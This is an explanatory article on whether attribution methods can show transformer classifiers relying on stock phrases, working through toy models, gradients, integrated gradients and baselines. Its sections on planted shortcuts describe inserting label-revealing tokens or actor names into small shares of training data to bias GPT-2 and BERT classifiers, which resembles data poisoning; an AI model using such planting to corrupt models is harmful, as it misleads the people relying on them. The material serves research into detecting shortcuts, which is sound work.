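# Can attribution methods show that a transformer text classifier relies on stock phrases instead of the intended concept?

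## What it means for a classifier to rely on a phrase

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as empathic or not empathic. Developers build one by having people label many texts and then training a model to reproduce the labels. The intended concept is what the labels are meant to capture, such as whether a reply shows empathy. Training only rewards agreement with the labels, so a model can also learn to use cues, which are words, phrases or surface patterns that correlate with a label. If most of the empathic replies in the training data contain the stock phrase "I'm sorry to hear that", a model can do well by reacting to that phrase. Such a decision rule is called a shortcut. It works on the training data but fails when the cue and the concept no longer occur together, for instance when someone types the phrase and adds nothing else.

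Researchers often propose feature attribution methods for detecting shortcuts. These methods score each word of an input by its contribution to the model's output, and software usually shows the scores as coloured highlighting over the text. The hope is that if the model relies on a stock phrase, the phrase will stand out. Judging whether this works requires some understanding of how the model gets from the words to the label, and a stricter definition of "relying on a phrase" than the everyday one.

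### From words to a label

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the neural network design that most current text classifiers use. A transformer is a stack of identical layers, each with an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) turned this stack into a general-purpose classifier, and its method is still the usual one.

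The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 of them in BERT), and puts a special classification token in front. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and adds a second list of the same length to it, number by number, to represent the token's position. In the smaller version of BERT, the result for each token is a vector of 768 numbers.

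The attention step mixes these vectors. As Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, sets out, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The new vector for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight w_ij is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the weights for each token add up to 1. Every layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel. The feed-forward network then applies a nonlinear function to each vector separately. At each step, the layer adds the old vector to the new one, which preserves earlier information. BERT has 12 of these layers in its base version and 24 in its large version.

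At the top, the classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token. It multiplies that vector by one set of weights per label to get the logits, which are the labels' raw scores. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities. With only two labels, a single logit z is enough, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 means 50%. Those output weights are the only new parameters. The other parameters come from earlier training on a fill-in-the-blank task over books and Wikipedia. Developers then adjust all the parameters together on the labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning.

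After the first layer, the vector at the position of "sorry" also contains information from "hear" and every other token. After the twelfth layer, the classifier computes the label from a single vector that combines information from the whole text. No number in the network is the contribution of "sorry", so anyone who wants to measure that contribution has to define it first.

Developers still use small fine-tuned classifiers instead of chat models in large part because they cost less. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The small models were competitive in accuracy and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The accuracy result may be out of date, since much stronger chat models have come out. But a developer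 who owns a fine-tuned model can also read its logits and inspect its internals, which a commercial interface seldom allows, and most attribution methods need at least the logits.

### What an attribution score is

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. For text, the features are tokens, and the prediction is usually the logit of the class in question. An attribution score is the number a method assigns to one token in one text.

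A contribution must be measured relative to a baseline, which is an input that stands for "no information", such as a text whose embeddings are all zero. Most additive methods aim to divide the difference between the logit of the real text and the logit of the baseline. They differ in how they divide it, and Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every method relies on assumptions to do so. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same token in the same model even if neither has a bug.

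### Two toy classifiers

An invented example makes the difficulties easier to see. Imagine a classifier that labels replies to people in distress as empathic or not, and suppose its logit for "empathic" is

f = 2ab + c

where a is 1 if the reply contains "sorry", b is 1 if it contains "hear", and c is 1 if it contains a clause that takes up the person's situation. Each is 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs "empathic" when the logit is above 0. The intended concept is c alone: a reply counts as empathic if and only if it engages with what the person said.

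| Reply | a | b | c | Logit f | Probability of "empathic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Things will look up soon." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I'm sorry." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Sorry, I don't want to hear about it." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Losing your job a week after moving must be frightening." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "I'm sorry to hear that. Losing your job a week after moving must be frightening." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

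The toy model classifies the specific reply correctly, but it is more confident about the empty phrase, and equally confident about a rude reply that contains both words. Neither "sorry" nor "hear" has any effect alone, but together they add 2 points. An effect that tokens have only in combination is called an interaction. A different model with logit a + b + c would give the bare phrase the same 2 points and the last reply the same 3. The two models differ only on replies that contain just one of the two words. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) similarly compares a disease-risk model that outputs 80 when a patient has both fever and cough with a variant in which cough also adds to the output by itself, raising it to 90.

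The second toy covers the opposite case, where either of two cues is enough:

g = 2·min(1, p + q)

Suppose a classifier's logit is 0 when a reply contains neither of the stock phrases "I'm sorry to hear that" and "my heart goes out to you", and 2 when it contains either or both. Deleting one phrase from a reply that has both leaves the logit at 2. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrated this behaviour with a small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and called the problem saturation.

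The toy examples are crude, but the situation they represent is realistic. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sort the language of supportive replies into ten tactics. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is their example of emotional expression, a separate tactic from paraphrasing what the person said. A single template, which fixes the order of the tactics but not their wording, matched 83–90% of the replies that language models wrote in their main data and 60–83% in a held-out sample. People are less uniform. Of the 16,975 supportive messages that Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) collected from human participants in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, 97.5% were unique, but 13 consisted only of "I'm sorry to hear that" and another 13 only of "I am so sorry to hear that".

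The labels used to train real empathy classifiers are less tidy than c. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on about 10,000 pairs of posts and responses. Annotators graded three aspects of empathy as absent, weak or strong. As a sign of understanding, the generic "I understand how you feel" counts as weak and the specific "This must be terrifying" as strong. But expressing one's own feelings is a separate aspect, with "I feel really sad for you" as a strong case, and on that scale "I'm sorry to hear that" would probably count as at least weak. Whether a phrase is a shortcut therefore depends on what the labels are meant to measure, and a researcher who doesn't check this may fault a model for applying them correctly.

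### Correlation, reliance and highlighting

Three claims about a phrase are easy to confuse: that it correlates with a label in the data, that the model relies on it, and that an attribution method highlights it. Any of them can be true without the others.

A model relies on a cue if changing the cue while holding the concept fixed changes the model's logit or probability, even if the predicted label stays the same. Correlation between a cue and a label, by contrast, is a property of the dataset and can be measured without a model. Suppose that replies that address someone's situation also tend to contain the word "your". Then "your" correlates with the empathic label, perhaps strongly, but the toy model f has no term for it and so does not rely on it. If an attribution method gave "your" a high score, that would be a false positive.

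Real classifiers do not always rely on the phrases that correlate with a label in their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it (an odds ratio of 2.86). They point out that this correlation does not show whether a trained model uses the word. To test that, they had a language model edit cues out of the texts while preserving the correct label, and measured the shift in the classifier's probability. Of ten strongly correlated cues, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. Because both models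 learned from the same data, counts from that data could not have predicted the difference between them.

With the toy g, removing one stock phrase from a reply that contains both leaves the logit at 2, so by that test the model does not rely on the phrase. Removing it from a reply that contains only that phrase takes the logit to 0. The sensible reading is that the model does rely on the phrase and that the first reply was a poor test case. Removing both phrases at once avoids this problem but doesn't show which of them mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava removed cues jointly when several occurred in one text, so they treat the measured shift as an upper bound on each cue's individual effect.

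Whether a token is highlighted depends on the attribution method as well as the model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common methods on one film-review sentence and one BERT sentiment classifier. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one method, the lowest from two others, and a middling score from the fourth. The scores differed even though the model, and therefore any reliance it had on the name, was the same throughout.

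### Confirming, finding and measuring

People ask attribution methods to do rather different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The least demanding use of an attribution method is to confirm a suspicion. Suppose a researcher already thinks the empathy classifier relies on "I'm sorry to hear that" and wants to know whether the scores support this. The method must give high scores to cues the model uses and, just as important, low scores to cues it does not use. A method that gave high scores to every emotional word would seem to confirm any suspicion about emotional words. The "eastwood" case is a problem here too, because a developer who suspected that the model had tied certain names to a label would find support in one method's output and the opposite in another's.

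Finding a cue that nobody suspected is harder. Bastings and colleagues note that developers usually do not know the shortcut in advance, so this is the task they would most like attribution methods to do. The cue has to rank at or near the top in text after text, because no one will read far down thousands of ranked lists. A person also has to recognise it. A single odd token is easy to spot, but a phrase appears as separate highlights on "sorry", "hear" and perhaps "that", and the reader must work out that they belong together. Rules about word order or grammar are even harder to recognise, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple one from a dozen highlights.

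Measuring how much a phrase matters is the most demanding task, because the size of the score has to be meaningful, not only its rank. Even in the toy f, where everything is known, the answer depends on the scale. Removing the stock phrase always lowers the logit by 2 points. It lowers the probability by 38 percentage points when the phrase stands alone (0.88 to 0.50), which flips the label, and by 22 when a specific clause comes with it (0.95 to 0.73), which doesn't. The formula also doesn't determine how much "sorry" matters compared with "hear", because the 2 points are added only when both words are present. Separate scores for the two words therefore depend on how the method divides those points.

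### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Most later work on testing attribution methods relies on this distinction. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation for it.

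Plausibility is especially misleading with stock phrases, because it is plausible both that the classifier relies on the phrase and that it relies on the intended concept. Someone who trusts the empathy classifier will accept a highlight on "losing your job", and someone who has read too many canned condolences will accept one on "sorry to hear", but neither reaction is evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

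Explanations can also help people make better decisions without showing which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve.

It is less clear what to test instead. A common check is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this check to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Both toy examples violate this assumption. In g, a method could correctly give one stock phrase a high score and still do poorly on the deletion test, because the other phrase would keep the logit at 2. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*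 (2026) still describes faithfulness as measurable only through proxies, which each rely on their own assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, rather than asking whether it is faithful in general. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and critics can always find one. For stock phrases, faithfulness can be tested if someone knows beforehand what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting the shortcut themselves. They inserted artificial tokens that gave away the label into part of the training data, then checked that the resulting model scored close to 100% on texts where only those tokens predicted the label, while a model trained without the planted data scored 50%, the level of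 chance.

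## How classifiers pick up stock phrases and sentiment words

Real datasets contain words that predict the label even though nobody added them for that purpose. These words come from the habits of the people who write and label the texts, and training does not distinguish them from evidence for the intended concept.

### Why training rewards any predictive cue

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In the simplest case, the logit contains a term w·x, where x is 1 if a reply contains "I'm sorry to hear that" and 0 otherwise. If p is the predicted probability of "empathic" and y is the label (1 or 0), the slope of the average loss over N replies with respect to w is

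(1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i) · x_i

and each training step moves w in the opposite direction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training replies contain the phrase, and annotators labelled 180 of those empathic. An untrained model gives every reply a probability of about 0.5, so the slope is (180 · (−0.5) + 20 · 0.5) / 1,000 = −0.08, and w goes up. It keeps rising until the predicted probabilities of the 200 replies add up to 180. If the model has nothing else to go on, that happens at a logit of about 2.2, or a probability of 0.9.

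The formula does not depend on whether the phrase has anything to do with empathy. A better predictor can stop w from growing, because the differences p − y are close to 0 once the rest of the model gets the 200 replies right. But a fixed string of words is a much simpler pattern than engagement with someone's situation, so the model will probably learn the phrase first. And if annotators sometimes label an empty reply empathic because it contains the phrase, the concept alone cannot predict those labels, so the phrase stays useful however well the model learns the concept.

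A transformer has no single weight for a phrase, but the same formula applies to its output weights if x is replaced by an entry of the final vector. Training also adjusts the earlier layers to produce entries that reduce the loss.

### Annotators' habits

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the three-label task from *UNMASK*, in which a model judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). For the two large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers took shortcuts. One was to contradict a premise by negating it, which made "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strong signs of contradiction. The workers also seem to have followed the worked example in SNLI's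 instructions, which turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of hypotheses that follow from the premise. A simple word-counting classifier that never saw the premise got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

A model can ignore the exceptions and lose very little training accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 combined a negation word with a hypothesis that follows from the premise. Getting all of those wrong would lower a model's training accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

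Two other datasets support the view that writers' habits are the cause. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) built its pairs from existing questions and answers, and negation words no longer marked the hypotheses that did not follow. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the sentences, but only one of the three was when experts wrote them.

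Gururangan and colleagues tested models that predate BERT, but *UNMASK* showed the same problem in BERT and RoBERTa. The problem is also hard to fix afterwards. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in pairs with the other two labels and becomes a cue for those. Each pair is labeled correctly, so checking the labels one by one would not reveal the problem.

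### Writing conventions

Other cues come from the conventions of a genre. Film reviewers often end with a score, and *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early paper on sentiment classification, took its labels from the stars or numbers that reviewers gave. A score left in the text therefore almost reveals the label. *Seeing stars* (2005) removed such ratings before training, but some later datasets kept them. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) looked for the smallest edits that would flip a classifier's label. They concluded that a RoBERTa model with 95.9% accuracy on film reviews may ignore the rest of the review and use only a score such as "7/10". Film reviews also contain many longer stock phrases. *Classifier Language Models* (2025), which merges recurring word sequences into single tokens, lists "don't waste your time", "highly recommended"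 and "one of the best".

In toxicity detection, the best-known cues are names of social groups. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti explain in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) that people often mention these groups to insult them, so words like "gay" occur disproportionately in toxic training comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tested two versions of Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, on 77,000 template sentences. The first version gave harmless sentences high scores if they contained such words, and the later version still did so, but less. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found a related problem in two more recent hate-speech classifiers, which flagged 7.81% and 31.16% of its harmless examples of queer slang as toxic.

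Sometimes the raters' labels already reflect the cue. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gives the example "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four in five raters in the control group called it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. If a classifier were trained on the control group's labels, reacting to the word "gay" would be correct according to those labels.

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) found a real stock phrase in a toxicity dataset, where a cluster of Wikipedia comments all began with "redirect talk:" followed by a page title. This opening apparently pushed the model strongly toward the non-toxic label. Counts of how often individual words occurred with each label did not associate either "redirect" or "talk" with the non-toxic label, so checking only single words would have missed the phrase.

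### Actor names as planted shortcuts

Unlike in the cases above, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) controlled the strength of the cue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, using actors' names in film reviews. These names are a realistic cue, since *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) had found that a simple word-based review classifier relied heavily on such names even though nobody had planted them.

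The ActorCorr dataset modifies a standard set of IMDb reviews. The researchers used software to find actors' names and cut each review to two sentences, around a name if there was one. They then picked a "Good" actor, such as Tom Hanks, and a "Bad" actor, such as Nicolas Cage. They put the Good actor's name in a small number of positive training reviews and the Bad actor's name in a small number of negative ones. The choice of actors was arbitrary, and replacements matched the original actor's gender. The classifier was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned to answer a prompt with "A" for negative or "B" for positive. Each of about 10,000 test reviews had three versions, one with the original actor, one with the Good actor and one with the Bad actor.

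With each name in 0.3% of the training reviews, the average accuracy over four pairs of actors was as follows.

| Test review | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicts the review, accuracy falls by an average of 33 points to 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The drop is 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones. The 0.3% figure represents only 72 of 24,862 reviews, and the paper misprints it once as 0.03%.

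At a frequency of 1%, the model correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews containing the Good actor's name, depending on the actor. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, the average effect was still clear, but the paper's appendix shows uneven results for individual actors. Accuracy on negative reviews fell by 16 points with Morgan Freeman's name and 15 with Cate Blanchett's, but by less than one point with Meryl Streep's or Tom Hanks's. So two dozen examples can create a shortcut, but don't always. Only one model was trained per pair and frequency, so it is hard to tell whether the actor or chance in training made the difference.

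A name can mislead the classifier even when it predicts the label imperfectly. Eshuijs and colleagues also varied purity, the share of a name's planted appearances that carry the matching label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, a name that contradicted the label still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

These numbers probably overstate the effect names would have in whole reviews. Two sentences often contain little opinion, and the model got only 77% right even with the original actors. That leaves large differences between p and y, which a name can reduce. A full review would give the model more evidence, so the same 72 names might matter less.

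### How the name reaches the label

Eshuijs and colleagues then used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that carry the effect. They ran the model on a positive review with the Bad actor's name, and again with a random name of the same gender and token length. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output from the second run. If this changes the difference between the logits for "A" and "B", that component carries some of the name's effect. They could separate direct effects on the label from indirect ones by restricting which later components received the replaced output.

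A few attention heads in the last two layers had most of the direct effect. The most important ones, in the final layer, attended more to the planted name than to random names. Their output at the last token, where the model produces its answer, shifted the logits towards the associated label. The researchers call these heads Label Heads. Feed-forward networks (MLPs) had almost no direct effect, but they supplied the information the Label Heads used, and the first-layer MLP mattered most. The researchers propose that early MLPs add learned associations to the vectors at the name's position, and that late attention heads carry those associations to the output, where they shift the prediction towards a label.

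GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vectors at the name's position contain no information about the words that follow it. If a reviewer names the actor and then complains of falling asleep, GPT-2 has already computed the name's contribution to the prediction before it reaches the complaint. BERT also uses the words that follow, and Eshuijs and colleagues did not test whether it handles names the same way.

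To test this account, they ran reviews with a random name and replaced only the activations along this route with those from the run with the Bad actor. This reproduced 57% of the damage on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones, so the circuit is much, but not all, of the mechanism. In the model they examined, switching off the Label Heads cut the average drop from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. They also built an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, on these heads.

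The circuit involved more components when the names were rarer. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from a random one.

### Empathy and its formulas

In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, raters gave the replies of three language models between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the replies of people with a background in psychology 3.71. The models' template opens with an optional expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", followed by paraphrase and validation, and then advice and information mixed with more paraphrase. The study did not test whether the template causes the high ratings. Because 97–100% of the models' replies also paraphrased the person's situation, stock phrases and engagement with that situation appear in the same reply, often in the same sentence. A classifier trained on such ratings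 would therefore have few examples from which to learn to separate the two.

Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the phrase. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, they collected ratings of replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral to 120 Reddit posts, and fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the 200 most frequent words and word pairs and 20 emojis. "Sorry" and "really sorry" had positive weights, significant at the 5% level. Emojis had the largest weights, but of those only the broken heart was significant. The evidence for the apologies is modest because, with about 220 features, around 11 would pass that threshold by chance, and "day" and "environment" passed it too.

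Mistral apologised more than the other two models but got the lowest average rating, 3.74, against 4.04 for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.02 for Llama 2. In the regression, which held the other words constant, apologies went with higher ratings. A classifier trained on these ratings could therefore learn a positive or a negative weight for "sorry", depending on what else it had learned to use.

Human ratings may themselves favour stock phrases. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with experts on 200 supportive conversations. The crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 questions. In one dataset, where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker read it as validating or understanding in 48% of the conversations. The researchers suspect that lay raters go by apparent good intentions.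 If so, they would reward a stock condolence because it signals good intentions, even though it conveys little else.

In the 2026 coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. A classifier's input is only the text, so the label "empathy" has to refer to something that can appear in a reply.

### When a cue belongs to the concept

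Some influential words are legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. A sentiment classifier should use "awful" in a film review, for example, because the word expresses negative sentiment. A practical test is to change only the cue and ask whether a careful reader would change the label. A reader usually would if "awful" became "superb", but not if a complaint named Tom Hanks instead of Nicolas Cage.

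Whether a sentiment word is good evidence for a label depends on the task. For toxicity, "awful" is weak evidence, because people also use it to describe the weather or their own day. For stance, meaning whether a writer supports or opposes something, the word can appear on either side, and "It would be awful if this bill failed" supports the bill. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They are terrible", which is toxic after a sentence about immigrants and harmless after one about computers. A comment can also be toxic without negative sentiment, as in "You are so smart for a woman", an insult phrased as a compliment.

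A weak cue can deserve some weight, so the question is often whether the model gives it too much. Nejadgholi and colleagues added short sentences of the form "They are ..." to random tweets and measured how a RoBERTa toxicity classifier's output changed. Very negative adjectives raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.22 on average, and neutral or positive ones by 0.01 at most. That weighting looks reasonable, but when the subject was Black people, gay people or Muslims, even very positive adjectives pushed the classifier towards "toxic", and when it was disabled people, even negative ones had no effect. In this sentence pattern, the only one tested, the group's name outweighed the sentiment.

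Ratings such as "7/10" are a borderline case of a shortcut. The score is the reviewer's verdict, so it is excellent evidence of their opinion. But relying on it is a shortcut if the developer wants a model that can read opinions in prose, for instance in forum posts without scores.

Empathy is often defined too vaguely to test whether a classifier relies on stock phrases instead of the concept. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, examined 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets, whose labels ranged from a single overall rating to specific behaviours such as types of question. They trained models on one task and then another, and found that tasks that directly labelled specific components of empathy improved results more often and worsened them less often. Labels for separate components, like those of Sharma and colleagues, at least make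 it possible to judge whether "I'm sorry to hear that" is a shortcut. With a single rating of "empathy", a high attribution score for "sorry" could reflect either a shortcut or part of the concept, and no attribution method can distinguish the two.

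## Scores computed inside the model: gradients, relevance and attention

Some attribution methods compute scores from the network's internal numbers, without deleting or replacing any words. They use the slope of the logit, the share of the logit that came through each unit, or the attention weights. The two toy classifiers are small enough to work through most of these methods by hand. In f = 2ab + c, "sorry" and "hear" raise the score only when both are present, and in g = 2·min(1, p + q), either of two stock phrases is enough for the full score.

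### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay the same. Training software already computes gradients for the model's weights, and it can compute them for the embeddings in the same way. One forward pass produces the logit, and one backward pass produces all the gradients.

In the smaller BERT a token's embedding has 768 numbers, so its gradient has 768 numbers too, and a method has to reduce them to one score. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the usual options. For a token with embedding (e_1, ..., e_n) and gradient (d_1, ..., d_n), they are:

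- L1 norm: |d_1| + ... + |d_n|
- L2 norm: √(d_1² + ... + d_n²)
- mean: (d_1 + ... + d_n) / n
- gradient times input: e_1·d_1 + ... + e_n·d_n

The method used to reduce a token's gradient to a single score can change the answer. Take a token with the embedding (−1, 1, 1) and the gradient (0.6, −0.8, 0.2). The gradient's L1 norm is 1.6, its L2 norm is about 1.02, its mean is 0, and gradient times input is −1.2. So the same token in the same model can look important by either norm, irrelevant by the mean, or like evidence against the label by gradient times input.

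The two norms are never negative, so they can show that a token matters but not which label it supports. Lopardo and colleagues ran seven methods on the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable" with a sentiment classifier. All seven gave "questionable" a high score, but only gradient times input and LIME, a method that removes words, marked it as evidence against the positive label.

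Gradient times input has the clearest rationale. In a linear model, where each feature x_i adds w_i·x_i to the logit, the product is exactly the feature's contribution. In a network it is only an estimate. For f, the gradients are 2b for "sorry", 2a for "hear" and 1 for the specific clause. With everything present, the scores are therefore 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, but the logit is 3. Each of the two words gets credit for the full 2 points because removing either one would lower the logit by 2. As a share of the total score, the stock phrase appears to supply 80% of the logit, when it supplies 67%.

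The result for g is worse. With both phrases present, p + q is 2, well past the point where g levels off, so a small change to either input has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is every score derived from them, even though the two phrases supply the whole logit. This saturation problem follows from what a gradient measures. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, gradient methods explain the derivatives of the logit, not the logit itself.

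Converting the logit to a probability adds further saturation. The slope of a probability P is P(1 − P) times the slope of the logit, a factor of 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.048 at P = 0.95. Gradients of the probability therefore shrink on the texts where the model is most confident, which is a good reason to work with the logit.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by averaging the slope over a whole route from a baseline to the real text. If F is the logit, x the input and x′ the baseline, the integrated gradients score of input number i is

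IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

The path from the baseline to the real text is a straight line, along which α increases from 0 to 1. A token's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding.

With an all-zero baseline, all three inputs to f equal α along the route. The gradients for "sorry" and "hear" are both 2α, which averages 1, and the gradient for the clause is always 1. Each input therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to the logit of 3. For g, p + q equals 2α. The slope is 2 on the first half of the route and 0 on the second, so each phrase scores 1 and the scores add up to 2.

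The sums come out right for a general reason. As α grows, F changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)·∂F/∂x_i, and adding up a rate of change over the whole route gives the total change. Therefore

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. Gradient times input lacks it except in special cases such as linear models.

Software approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. With m equal steps ending at the real text, "sorry" in f gets 1 + 1/m. A single step gives 2, which is gradient times input, and 20 steps give 1.05. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, and recommend checking this and adding steps if the sum is off. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) settled on 300 steps in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*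 for a RoBERTa model that measures agency, meaning how far a text expresses goals and the ability to pursue them. The 300 steps took 0.45 seconds per short tweet.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method divides it. Suppose the route for f first adds "sorry", then "hear", then the clause. "Sorry" gets 0, because it changes nothing while "hear" is absent, and "hear" gets 2. If "hear" is added before "sorry", "hear" gets 0 and "sorry" gets 2. Both routes satisfy completeness. The straight line adds the two words at the same rate, so each gets 1.

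Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If two inputs play interchangeable roles and have equal values, they should get equal scores, and the paper presents a proof that no other single path guarantees this. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. Neither the symmetry argument nor these conditions show that the even split is a fact about the classifier.

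The even split also hides the interaction. A classifier with logit a + b + c would get the same scores of 1, 1 and 1 for this reply, even though "sorry" alone raises its logit. Three equally bright highlights therefore don't show whether the model reacts to the separate words or to the phrase. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions.

The score for a real phrase may not be split evenly among its words. Aghababaei and colleagues found that in a sentence containing "are not lazy", most of the score went to "not". They wanted the display to credit the phrase, so they added up the scores of grammatically linked words. This makes the highlighting easier to read, but the groups come from grammar software, not from measurements of the classifier. They also set scores to zero if their sign disagreed with the overall prediction, because such scores might confuse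 readers. This is a bad idea for an audit, because it would hide a stock phrase that pushed against the predicted label.

The 2017 paper includes an early case of an attribution method finding an unwanted cue. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to recognise what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The method mostly highlighted sensible triggers like "how many", but it also highlighted "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions. The paper reports no test with the name removed or swapped, so the result suggests a shortcut but doesn't confirm it.

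### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients divide up the difference between two logits, so a new baseline changes what there is to divide. For the reply that contains "sorry", "hear" and the specific clause, the toy f gives:

| Baseline contains | "sorry" | "hear" | Clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "sorry" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "sorry" and "hear" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
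| The clause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every row is correct for its own comparison. The third row shows what the clause adds to a bare condolence, and the fourth shows what the condolence adds to a specific reply. An input that is the same in the baseline and the text always gets a score of 0, whether or not the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two inputs. When one input is moved into the baseline, the other gets the entire score.

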